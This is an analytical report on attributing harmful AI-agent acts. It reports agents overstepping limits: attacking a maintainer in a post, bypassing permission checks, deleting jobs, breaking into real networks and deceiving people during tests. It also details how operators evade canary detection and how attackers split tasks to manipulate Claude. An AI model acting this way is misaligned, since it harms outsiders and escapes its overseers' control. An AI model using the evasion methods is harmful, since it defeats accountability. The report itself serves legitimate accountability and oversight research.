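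Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an AI. He favours the first explanation because the agent researched and wrote too quickly for a person, later apologised, and attacked nobody else. He also notes evidence against it: the operator cannot be verified, kept the agent running for six days after the attack, and may have invented the configuration file that they published. These estimates come from one person, who was the post's target, and no outsider has seen a log of the messages between the operator and the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

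If the agent's models ran on providers' servers, those companies probably held the missing records. Switching providers spreads the records across several companies, but each one still has an account that it charged for the calls. Shambaugh had no way to tell a provider which of its many sessions to look at.

### How a canary connects the two sets of records

Chocron and colleagues propose to connect an agent to the account that runs it with a canary, a distinctive signal placed in content the agent will read, which the provider can later look for in its logs. Their protocol has five parties. The victim reports the harm to an authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. The operator runs the agent on a model that the provider serves to the operator's account. The authority and the provider trace the agent together, without cooperation from the operator or the agent.

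1. The authority works out what the agent reads, chooses a canary that fits, and places it there.
2. It notes when the agent read the canary and sets a narrow time window around that moment, with some allowance for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. It sends the canary and the window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches the text that its models received in every session active during the window.
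5. The provider ranks the sessions that match and identifies their accounts. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the results to the authority for investigation or legal process.

The first step would have been easy in the matplotlib case, because the operator had told the agent to check GitHub regularly for mentions and respond to comments. A maintainer working with the authority could have replied to the agent with a comment containing a made-up reference code. The provider whose model processed the comment would then have had a log entry linking the code to an account.

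It is harder to get the canary to an agent that nobody can contact, because the authority has to guess where the agent will go next and leave the canary there, for example in a file that triggers an alert when something opens it. The guess is easier if the agent keeps returning to one victim or is working through a company's servers in order. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anybody either.

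The time window keeps the search manageable by limiting it to sessions that were active at about the right time. The authority also doesn't need to know the model beforehand, since it can send the same request to several providers. It may not always have to plant a canary, because Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long passage from the agent's input as one if it is unique within the window. A victim that kept an unusual error message its server sent to an intruder might therefore already have a canary, as long as the provider hasn't deleted its logs.

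A match shows that the planted content reached a model through a particular account at a particular time, but not that the account's owner ran the harmful agent. A bystander might have pasted the maintainer's comment into a chatbot to ask what it meant. Investigators can reduce this risk by putting the canary where few others will read it and by repeating the test with a new canary. The account might also belong to a company that resells access to the model, in which case only that company's records can identify the customer.

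The protocol also assumes that the provider searches honestly. Chocron and colleagues exclude compromised or colluding providers from its scope. Trusting the provider is reasonable when the suspect is an ordinary customer, but not when the agent may belong to the developer, as the wiki agents did.

### Canaries made of words and canaries made of meaning

The simplest canary is an exact string of characters, such as a case number or an unusual filename, which Chocron and colleagues call a lexical canary. In their experiments, a plain text search found every reference code they had put into a conversation and every random identifier in a server's response, provided the string had reached the model. They don't report a separate false-match rate for these strings, but two long random identifiers should practically never be the same.

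The string may not reach the model, because many agents clean up or summarise a web page before the model reads it, and a voice agent's speech recognition may mishear a code. In tests on hacking agents, the researchers put a filter between the target server and the agent to remove anything resembling a tracking code. Random identifiers in filenames still reached the model 90 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those in the page's hidden descriptive tags. An authority should therefore put the string in something the agent needs, such as a link it has to follow.

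An operator who wants to avoid detection can easily defeat lexical canaries by running everything through a second model that rewrites it. The researchers designed semantic canaries for this case, which are properties of the content. In a phone call, these might be the caller's mood and how the caller frames the subject. A web page might belong to a local business, have a photo gallery and require a log-in. Rewording leaves these properties in place, and the provider can use a trained classifier to look for them.

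A single property, such as the caller being angry, can't identify an account because many sessions share it. The authority therefore draws several properties at random from a long list, keeps the draw secret from the operator, and writes them all into the content. The provider reports a match if it finds enough of them in one session. The list should contain only properties that are fairly common in ordinary content, so that they don't look suspicious, and that agents need for their work, so that the operator can't remove them without making the agent less effective. For example, a scam agent that can't tell what its victim is upset about will be worse at manipulating the victim.

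Keeping the draw secret also makes evasion harder. Suppose the list has 30 properties, the authority plants five, and the provider needs to find three. An operator who knows the list but not the draw has to remove at least three of the planted five. If the operator's filter erases 10 of the 30 everywhere, evasion succeeds about 19 percent of the time. Erasing 15 succeeds half the time, and only erasing at least 28 guarantees success. These figures assume the provider's classifier finds every planted property that remains.

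### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings. The first used synthetic conversations, each with twelve turns between a user and an assistant. The second used web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In the third, an agent built on a small Qwen model tried to break into 15 purpose-built websites, each containing a hidden text to find.

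The table shows the results when the researchers planted five properties. In "rephrasing", the operator's filter rewords everything without knowing the list of properties. In "targeted rewriting", the filter knows the list and changes each property it finds into a different one. False matches are the share of unmarked inputs that passed the test.

| Setting | Marked and unmarked material | Properties needed for a match | Detected without evasion | After rephrasing | After targeted rewriting | False matches |
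|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 180,000 marked, 180,000 unmarked | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | marked pages from a pool of 10,000, about 200,000 unmarked | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 28 marked runs, 150 unmarked | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewording alone achieved little, except in conversations. Targeted rewriting was far more effective there, and an operator who knows the list can escape most of the time at this setting. Web pages held up better because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text, so a filter that changes one instance leaves others. A conversation turn is short, so it has fewer places to hide a property.

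Planting more properties helps detection. With nine in a conversation and four needed for a match, detection was 99.4 percent without evasion and 47 percent after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and lost 28 percent of the names and 27 percent of the numbers in them, a serious problem for a scammer who depends on names and amounts of money. Evasion may still be easier than the calculation above suggests, because a filter built on a language model can work through the whole list for every message.

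In the hacking exercises, the filter's effect on the agent's performance is less clear. The agent found the hidden text in 46 percent of runs on unmarked sites. When the researchers planted six properties, it succeeded in 39 percent of runs without a filter and 17 percent with targeted rewriting. With five planted, it did slightly better with the rewriting (25 percent) than without it (21 percent). There were few runs, and planting properties alone moved the success rate up or down by a similar amount, so the results support the claim that filtering generally lowers performance, but not a precise estimate of how much.

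An operator who knew even more could refuse to process anything that contains too many properties from the list. At strict settings, this filter discarded 84 percent of ordinary conversations, 46 percent of web pages and 43 percent of hacking sessions. Discarding that much would ruin most scam businesses, which depend on conversations, but would matter less to an intruder who can try another server.

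The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be somewhat too high. The marked pages were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to work from, and the researchers did not compare pages of equal length. They also played the provider's role. Their speed test for lexical canaries went up to 13,000 documents, and search time rose in proportion to the number of documents. It remains to be shown whether a large provider could run the semantic search across its live traffic at a tolerable cost.

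### False matches in a large search

Even a false-match rate of 1.5 percent produces about 150 false matches alongside the right one if 10,000 sessions are active in the time window. How far an authority can reduce this number depends on how many features it uses and how they are related.

Suppose that each of five features appears in an unrelated session one time in 20, independently of the others, and that the provider requires all five. The chance that an unrelated session matches is (1/20)^5, or one in 3.2 million, so a search of a million sessions yields about 0.3 false matches on average. Requiring a sixth such feature cuts this to about 0.016. If the provider instead accepts at least four of the five, to allow for a feature that the agent's software has removed, the average rises to about 30.

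Real features tend to occur together. Angry callers often have a complaint, and people with a complaint often ask for a manager. If two of the five features always appear together, the second adds no information, and the million sessions yield about six false matches instead of 0.3. If all five always appear together, they provide no more information than one feature, and the sessions yield 50,000 false matches.

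The hacking exercises show how large this effect can be. On average, an unmarked session set off 6.3 of the 28 property detectors, or 22.5 percent. If the detectors responded independently at that rate, seven chosen at random would all respond in about one session in 34,000. Chocron and colleagues measured 1.8 percent, or about one session in 56. The measured figure is rough because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, all from the same 15 websites, but sampling error can hardly explain a gap of this size. A few pages that set off nearly all the detectors would be enough to produce the gap. The researchers make no general claim about how properties occur together, and say that it has to be measured for each list.

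An authority can also run the test twice, with new properties each time, and keep only the accounts that match both times. If the two results were independent, a 1.5 percent rate would fall to about 0.02 percent, or two accounts in 10,000. But a company that uses agents to answer complaints may match both times for the same innocent reason. For important cases, a random code that reaches the model intact is much stronger evidence than a set of common properties. Chocron and colleagues recommend that the provider's abuse team or a legal process review any match before anyone acts on it.

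### Identifiers and signed delegation

Canaries are useful after an agent has attracted suspicion. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that agents instead identify themselves from the start, partly because an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident. Each running instance of an AI system would have an identifier, somewhat like an aircraft's registration number, that others could use to look up information about it, possibly including whom to contact if it malfunctions.

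An identifier alone proves little because anybody can copy it. It becomes evidence when it comes with a digital signature, which the signer produces with a secret key and others can check with a matching public key. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, have been working on such a scheme, called Web Bot Auth, that lets automated programs sign their requests to websites. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the secret key. If that key belongs to a company that runs agents for millions of customers, the website's operator learns the company's name but still needs the company's records to find the customer.

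Signed delegation also connects the agent with the person or organisation it acts for. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose building it on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons. The user first proves their identity to a service that both the user and the websites trust. The agent then receives a signed statement of who authorised it and what it may do, which it shows to the websites it uses. A website can check the signature and refuse requests outside the permitted tasks.

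Such a statement would help an investigator because it identifies the user and records what the agent was permitted to do. If it allows an agent to read public statistics and the agent attacks the server instead, the attack exceeds the written permission. The user may still have ordered the attack elsewhere. A thief who steals the agent's credentials can also act under the user's name until the permission expires or somebody revokes it.

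| Method | What a valid result proves | Who has to take part | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | Planted content reached a model through a particular account | An authority and the model provider | The provider scans every session in the window, and innocent customers may come under review |
| Signed agent identifier | The request came from a holder of the agent's key | The issuer of the identifier, the operator, and the websites that check it | Websites can recognise the same agent on each visit |
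| Signed delegation | A particular user's credentials authorised the agent for stated tasks | The user, an identity service, the agent's software, and the websites that check it | Websites may learn on whose behalf the agent acts |

An issuer could protect the user's privacy by giving websites a pseudonym and revealing the name only under a legal order. But the issuer would then hold a record linking the pseudonym to a person, which a hacker or a government might want. Chocron and colleagues say an advantage of their protocol is that ordinary operators do not register in advance or continuously identify themselves.

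The main weakness of both kinds of identification is that operators can choose not to take part. A criminal can leave out the identifier, and an agent that breaks into a server doesn't identify itself. Identification helps most where websites turn away agents without it. GitHub, for instance, could require every automated account to carry a signed delegation, which would have made the matplotlib agent's operator much easier to find. Shambaugh calls for rules on identification and traceability that platforms would be obliged to enforce. But such rules would also give dishonest operators a reason to make their agents pass as people.

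### Models on the operator's own machines

A canary can't lead to an account when someone runs an openly available or stolen model on their own computer, because no account exists. The operator keeps the only log of the model's inputs and can delete it, although a developer may be able to recognise a stolen model from its output. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their protocol, arguing that even malicious operators usually prefer hosted models because these are easy to use and more capable. Shambaugh expects locally run models to keep improving, which would weaken that preference.

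Some operators will combine the two arrangements. A local model could read outside messages and pass only short, neutral instructions to a hosted model. The local model would act as the kind of filter the experiments tested, and the operator would have to accept the loss of any information it left out.

Investigators have to trace a fully local agent through the evidence it leaves elsewhere. The agent still needs a network connection and often an email address, a rented server or an account on a platform, and the companies that supply these may know who paid. A signed identifier could also work with a local model, since the signature depends on the agent's software, not on where the model runs, but the operator would have to choose to use it.

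### From an account to a government

Finding the account doesn't establish who the customer is or who they work for. On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published its findings on an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the activity in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

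Anthropic, as the provider, could see much more of this attack than the victims could. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were running defensive tests. They had also divided the attack into small tasks, each of which looked harmless alone. A target would have seen only its own part of the attack, whereas Anthropic could compare the tasks across sessions and see how they fitted together. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. The company acknowledged that it could see only the hackers' use of Claude.

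Anthropic's records are direct evidence that its customers' accounts took part and that humans were giving orders. Whether those humans worked for the Chinese government is a separate question. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" that they did. Anthropic's report describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, but criminals and private contractors can be both. It does not explain what connected the accounts with China or with a government.

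Several security specialists objected. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained to CyberScoop that the report contained no indicators, such as network addresses or files, and left little room for outside validation. The targets and other security companies could have used indicators to search their own records for the same intruders and compare them with groups they already knew. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered doubts about the other main claim, Claude's share of the work, which also rests on logs that only Anthropic holds.

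IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reproduces a more unusual objection, in which someone gave Claude the report and asked whether it contained any evidence of Chinese state sponsorship. Claude answered that it contained none. A chatbot's opinion has no authority here, but anyone who reads the report can confirm that it gives no grounds for the attribution.

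Anthropic had not replied to these critics when IBTimes UK published its article, and BleepingComputer got no answer when it asked for technical information. A company can have good reasons not to answer, since publishing the indicators might warn the hackers or expose a victim, and some of the evidence may have come from a government that wanted it kept secret. This makes the silence less suspicious, but it doesn't give outsiders anything to check. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used public catalogue of hacking groups and methods, describes GTG-1002 more cautiously as a "likely China nexus" actor.

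Anthropic gave more of its reasoning in a later case. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* linked a group it calls GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. Anthropic said that one of the operators spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz", that the group had attacked military intelligence targets in Ukrainian and other European governments, and that its methods fitted Russian espionage. An impostor could fake the language and the handle, but the choice of targets is harder to fake, and other security companies that have followed Midnight Blizzard can compare it with their own records.

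## Acts by staff, contractors and outside testers

If the account behind a harmful act belongs to an employee of the developer, investigators must still establish whether that person was acting for the company. An engineer who points an agent at a rival's server may be following an order, breaking a rule or doing what the whole team does. The company has an interest in showing that the engineer broke a rule, because that makes it look more like a victim than a suspect.

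### Separating an insider's act from company policy

Suppose an engineer changes an agent's standing instructions, and a few days later the agent breaks into a supplier's database. The access log records the credential and device used to open the system, and the time. The change history records the exact change and the account that made it. These records tie the change to the engineer's account, but they don't show whether anyone else wanted it.

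Approval records can help show whether a company authorised an engineer's change. Many software teams require a second person to review a change before it goes live. If a reviewer with the proper authority approved the change, the company can hardly call it unauthorised, although the reviewer may have skimmed it or been an accomplice. Investigators should also check what the reviewer saw. If the engineer labelled the change "fix typo" when it also removed a restriction, the engineer was probably deceiving the reviewer.

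If nobody reviewed the change, it matters how unusual that was, which the company's written rule doesn't show. If the team made 200 changes in the past year and only this one skipped review, the engineer broke a rule that everyone else followed. If 60 other changes also skipped review and no manager objected, the rule was largely unenforced, and investigators can infer little about the engineer's intentions from the missing review.

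Messages, meeting notes and records of who opened which alert can show what managers knew and when. That knowledge has to concern the same kind of act as the incident. The Hugging Face intrusion is a borderline case. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a team inside OpenAI saw problematic behaviour by agents as early as late May, but that the company did not respond adequately. The agents had turned the package server Artifactory into a message board, and their activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the board, and agents set it up again on July 8. This is good evidence that people at OpenAI knew the agents were misusing an internal server, but much weaker evidence that anyone tolerated attacks on other companies, which nobody had yet connected with the agents.

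A company's response to earlier breaches by people counts in the same way. A company that warned or dismissed the last engineer who skipped review can more plausibly claim to forbid skipping review than one that did nothing.

### Means, motive and opportunity

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report regularly on insider risk under the headings of means, motive and opportunity. Means covers whether an insider has the skill and tools to do the harm and hide it. Motive covers whether the insider is inclined to do it. Opportunity covers whether access controls and monitoring would leave a chance to do it undetected. The guide covers risk before an incident, but investigators could use most of the same records afterwards.

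Knowing who had the opportunity to act narrows the list of suspects most. In their guide, Delaney and colleagues ask developers to count the employees and contractors who can query an internal model, retrain it or reach its weights, and to count separately those who can use versions with reduced safety filters, which companies use for testing. If a harmful act needed such a version, and 40 of a developer's 3,000 staff could use it, investigators can start with those 40 accounts. Delaney and colleagues also ask whether the developer logs every interaction, looks for unusual patterns of use, and requires more than one person to authorise sensitive operations.

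A suspect's means are harder to use as evidence because the model supplies some of the skill needed. A clerk with access to an unfiltered internal model might carry out an attack that once required a specialist. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how much more people can do with an internal model than with public ones, and to test whether it refuses harmful requests even from authorised staff. If the model refuses nothing, everyone who can use it is a possible suspect.

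Under motive, the guide lists background checks, the number of people the company flagged as a concern, and past violations of security rules, with or without proof of malicious intent. The violations are the most useful for distinguishing an insider's act from company policy, because they show how the company treated earlier breaches. Motive itself is often not enough to distinguish the two, since an employee who does something unprompted that would please the chief executive has the same apparent motive as one acting on the chief executive's instructions.

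Few outsiders would see any of this. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers give the insider material to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of the controls would help a malicious insider evade them. This is a good reason, but the public would still have to take a company's word about a rogue employee unless a regulator checked the records and reported its findings. Some insiders' acts may also never appear in the records. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic said its current security could not defend against sophisticated insiders.

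### When the log names the wrong person

All of this reasoning depends on a log entry that ties an act to a person, but a log may not show who acted. If six engineers share a service account, which is an account that belongs to a team or a program, the log shows only that the account was used. Investigators then need other evidence to determine which engineer used it, such as the device, the building's entry records or a chat message sent from the same machine a minute earlier. Sharing the account also lets each engineer plausibly deny the act.

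Missing logs aren't always evidence of tampering. If the company deletes all logs after 30 days, a gap from two months ago is expected. But if one night is missing from an otherwise complete record, somebody probably deleted it, and the people with permission to do so become suspects. They often include senior staff and security administrators, so the deletion doesn't specifically point to a low-ranking person acting without approval.

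Agents also make attribution harder when they run under an employee's identity, because the log records their actions under the employee's name, even while the employee is away. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a case inside Anthropic in which an employee's agent started further agents, whose old instructions bypassed permission checks. One of these agents deleted other jobs, probably unintentionally. Lemieux and Abouzeid have only medium confidence that an agent acted on its own in this case, and low confidence in any account of why. An investigator with only the access log might have accused the employee of sabotage. If each agent had its own credential, linked to the person who started it, the log would at least separate the employee's actions from the agent's.

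Responsibility can also shift from the agent to the employee. In one incident at Meta, an AI agent answered a question in a discussion thread and an engineer acted on the answer. Meta, quoted by Futurism, said that the agent had only replied, under a disclaimer, and that the trouble would not have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". According to press reports, however, the agent had posted its answer without the approval of the employee who had asked it for an analysis. Investigators would also want to know what was supposed to stop an agent from posting without approval, and what checks Meta required before staff acted on an agent's answer.

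Incidents involving contractors are even harder to attribute, because the developer may not hold the records of who used their log-ins. Press reports in 2026 described unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos through a contractor. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only a small set of cybersecurity partners in April and did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. With so few legitimate routes to the model, an investigator can quickly find the one an intruder used. It is harder to establish whether the contractor misused their own access, lent it to friends or lost it to a thief, since Anthropic's log would contain the same valid credential in each case. The contractor's employer might be able to tell from the device, or from two sessions open at once in different cities.

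### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before each conversation. Twice in the first half of 2025, xAI explained an embarrassing change to this prompt as something that somebody had done without permission.

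In February, users got Grok to show its instructions, which included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led xAI's engineering, wrote on X that an employee had added it without asking anyone. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk had played no part and that the company had removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out.

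On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI announced the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had been made to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated internal policies and bypassed its existing review process for changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

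Outsiders could confirm part of these accounts. In February they had the offending line from Grok's output. In May they had thousands of strange replies, which fitted a new instruction much better than a gradual drift in the model. But xAI's statement did not name anyone, give the wording of the instruction, include a change record, or explain who had approved or reviewed what. xAI said that it had investigated thoroughly, but mentioned no outside investigator.

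Several explanations therefore fit the public facts about May. An employee may have acted alone, or a senior person may have told an employee to skip the review. Somebody may have used a colleague's log-in, or an outsider may have stolen one. Commentators noted that Musk had often posted about the same subject, and some suspected that he had ordered the change. No public evidence shows that he did, and his posts are weak evidence because an employee who wanted to please or embarrass him could have picked the same subject.

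Calling the change "unauthorized" is also partly a judgment, because it depends on who at xAI could give permission and in what form. A change log can show that nobody reviewed a change, but it would not record a spoken instruction from somebody entitled to waive the review. xAI held all the records that could show whether the person who made the change had permission, such as messages from that night and the history of earlier unreviewed changes.

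If Babuschkin's account was right, one fairly new employee at xAI could change the instructions of a public product without anyone else reviewing the change. Somebody did something similar less than three months later. Either xAI had introduced a review after February that was easy to get around, or it already had one in February that staff did not have to use.

The published prompts let outsiders partly check xAI's account of the next incident. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to software upstream of the model, and accused no individual. Readers could compare this explanation with a dated record on GitHub, which had been impossible in May. The record showed that xAI had recently added a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and had then removed it. It did not show who had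 asked for the line, and readers still had to trust xAI that the published text was the one Grok received.

### The evaluations built by Irregular

An outside tester falls between a contractor and an independent organisation. It works with the developer's permission, often with models the public can't use, and may control the machines that run the tests. The company Irregular builds hacking exercises for AI developers. In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each announced that at least one of its models had broken into a real organisation's systems during an exercise in an Irregular environment.

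The exercises were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden text. The network was connected to the internet, though it should not have been. The table shows how the parties divided the work. It also includes a separate set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

| Models | Who set up the test | Who detected the problem | Who disclosed it | Main explanation |
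|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, four incidents | Irregular built the environments; Anthropic's prompt described them as offline | Anthropic, in July and August | Anthropic, on July 30 and in September | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration |
| OpenAI's | Irregular | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | OpenAI, on August 4 | A misconfiguration in the testing environment |
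| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Meta's statement does not identify the party | Meta, on August 5 | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, tested by UK AISI | UK AISI, which chose to allow internet access | UK AISI's security staff, on July 28 | UK AISI, on August 4 | Agents' persistence, combined with UK AISI's own choices in designing the test |

Anthropic found its incidents only because it reviewed its test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began reviewing 141,006 runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations that same day, identified three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.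 In the most serious case, four runs attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Irregular informed OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. The timing suggests that Irregular searched its other customers' tests because of Anthropic's warning, and Anthropic says that neither company had known of the open connection before. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar accident, in which a model attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. The model also found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI based its description of the damage on Irregular's unfinished investigation, so its account doesn't independently confirm Irregular's.

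Meta assigned blame most bluntly, with a spokesperson attributing the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters report, cites The Information's sources as saying that the model had altered the victim's internal environment. Irregular told Reuters that the incident involved the "exact same" problem with the environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective.

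The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach the internet, but the developers' choices also mattered. Anthropic's prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic also ran its models without the filters it puts on its products, to measure what the models could do, and it acknowledges that those filters would have blocked the behaviour. Both companies could have checked the network before the tests, watched the runs live or read the transcripts sooner. Anthropic lists these failures itself and says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

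The developers' customers and regulators may want to know who approved those choices. In an August letter, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta about its process for authorising reduced guardrails during tests, its own safeguards, and its ability to contain a model and detect unusual behaviour in real time (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Meta could not answer any of these questions just by saying that Irregular left a connection open.

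### Irregular's account of itself

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that every later disclosure concerned the issue Anthropic had made public on July 30, that this issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and that the cases were "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario", for example the story given to the model in one case and the underlying set of machines in the other, but outsiders still cannot tell how many exercises had the fault.

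The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* collects further objections. Irregular gave no total for the incidents, only terms such as "several" and "a handful". It attributed the clash between the fictional name and the real domain to "human oversight", but also argued that the domain was not widely known and that people can register new domains after a test has been designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, observed that these are three different causes: a failure of process, an unavoidable limit and an accident of timing. They call for different remedies. For example, rechecking the names regularly would help only if the domain had appeared after Irregular wrote the exercise.

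Woodward also complained that outside readers could not falsify anything in the post, which gave no dates or named owners for the corrective measures. When The Record had earlier asked Irregular what it meant by "no current open issues", the company declined to clarify whether this referred to faulty configurations or undisclosed incidents. Irregular may owe its customers confidentiality, and it says it waited for them to comment publicly first. But this means its public account depends partly on the companies that blame it.

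In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first scan had missed. The incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and again occurred in one of the same partner's exercises that had an unintended internet connection. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

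### Tests with the internet switched on

UK AISI made a different kind of mistake. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran one exercise 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, including the attempt to get malicious code into a software project using invented identities.

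The institute's security staff noticed through general monitoring when data left a test machine over Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. Nobody had set up a monitor for the exercise itself.

UK AISI couldn't blame a contractor's faulty connection, and it describes its own role in the incident. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk based on earlier models, and it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. In some runs, a prompt error also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to attack or deceive people on the internet.

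According to OpenAI, the task prompt listed the networks agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not cover how they could use the internet. "Unsanctioned" therefore means that an act crossed a boundary the institute intended but had only partly written down. xAI's "unauthorized" raises a similar problem, although few readers would think that by allowing downloads, a tester permits an agent to deceive a stranger.

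The institute's figures, unlike the Irregular cases, allow a comparison between models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos runs (21 percent) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 runs (3 percent) and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. The choice of model evidently mattered, as well as the permissive set-up. The size of the difference is uncertain because the runs were not independent, as one agent left accounts and messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public, so an outsider tracing the token could have attributed the act to the wrong company's model.

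According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models in the Irregular tests reached the internet because a third party's environment was misconfigured, while UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. This contrast is accurate, but it places the decisive choice outside Anthropic, which in both cases had supplied or permitted a version of its model without the usual filters.

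### One bad employee or a weak organisation

When a company blames one person, investigators can ask what another competent person would have done in the same job, with the same permissions, deadlines and reviewers. If many people in that position would eventually have made the same mistake, it is due more to the organisation than to the individual.

Most employees would probably not have added the line in Grok's February 2025 instructions that protected Musk and Trump from criticism, so the individual's judgement may explain what the line said. But by xAI's own account one person could make the change alone, so the company's controls also help explain how the line reached the public. The May incident adds to the case against the organisation, because a second unreviewed change within three months is more likely if the controls were weak than if the company had simply been unlucky with one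 new employee. Even so, a determined insider can get past good controls, for example by using a colleague's log-in to approve a change, and only someone with access to xAI's records could tell how difficult it was to avoid the review in May.

One person at Irregular may well have overlooked the real domain, but the name would have done no harm if the network had been closed, as everyone believed it was. The victims were harmed only because someone also left the connection open, nobody tested it, and nobody read the transcripts closely enough to notice. This went wrong at least once in January and again from April on, with several models, so one staff member's lapse is a poor explanation of the whole series. Lemieux and Abouzeid accordingly assign duties to both the developer, which controls the agent, and the testing partner, which controls the environment. They intend these duties to prevent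 the next incident, not to settle who is to blame.

The organisational explanation also has weaknesses. Investigators who look for a weak control after an accident nearly always find one, and the same weakness may have existed for years at companies where nothing happened. UK AISI's report is unusual in counting the runs that went well under the same conditions. The evidence about pressure on staff is thin. Public accounts of these cases contain a good deal about permissions and review, but little about deadlines or managers telling staff to hurry. Lemieux and Abouzeid consider whether the organisations had gradually come to accept dangerous practices as normal, and conclude that one episode at each is not enough to show this.

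An organisational finding can also leave nobody accountable. If a company concludes that many factors contributed and nobody should be blamed, staff may speak more freely to investigators, but a manager who ignored a clear warning also escapes blame. Investigators can avoid this by recording who was responsible for each decision: who approved the removal of the filters, who was supposed to test the connection, and who had the power to stop the runs. OpenAI has since given its responders such a power, and according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, they must now pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes. If a similar incident happens again, investigators can check the record to see whether anyone used that power.

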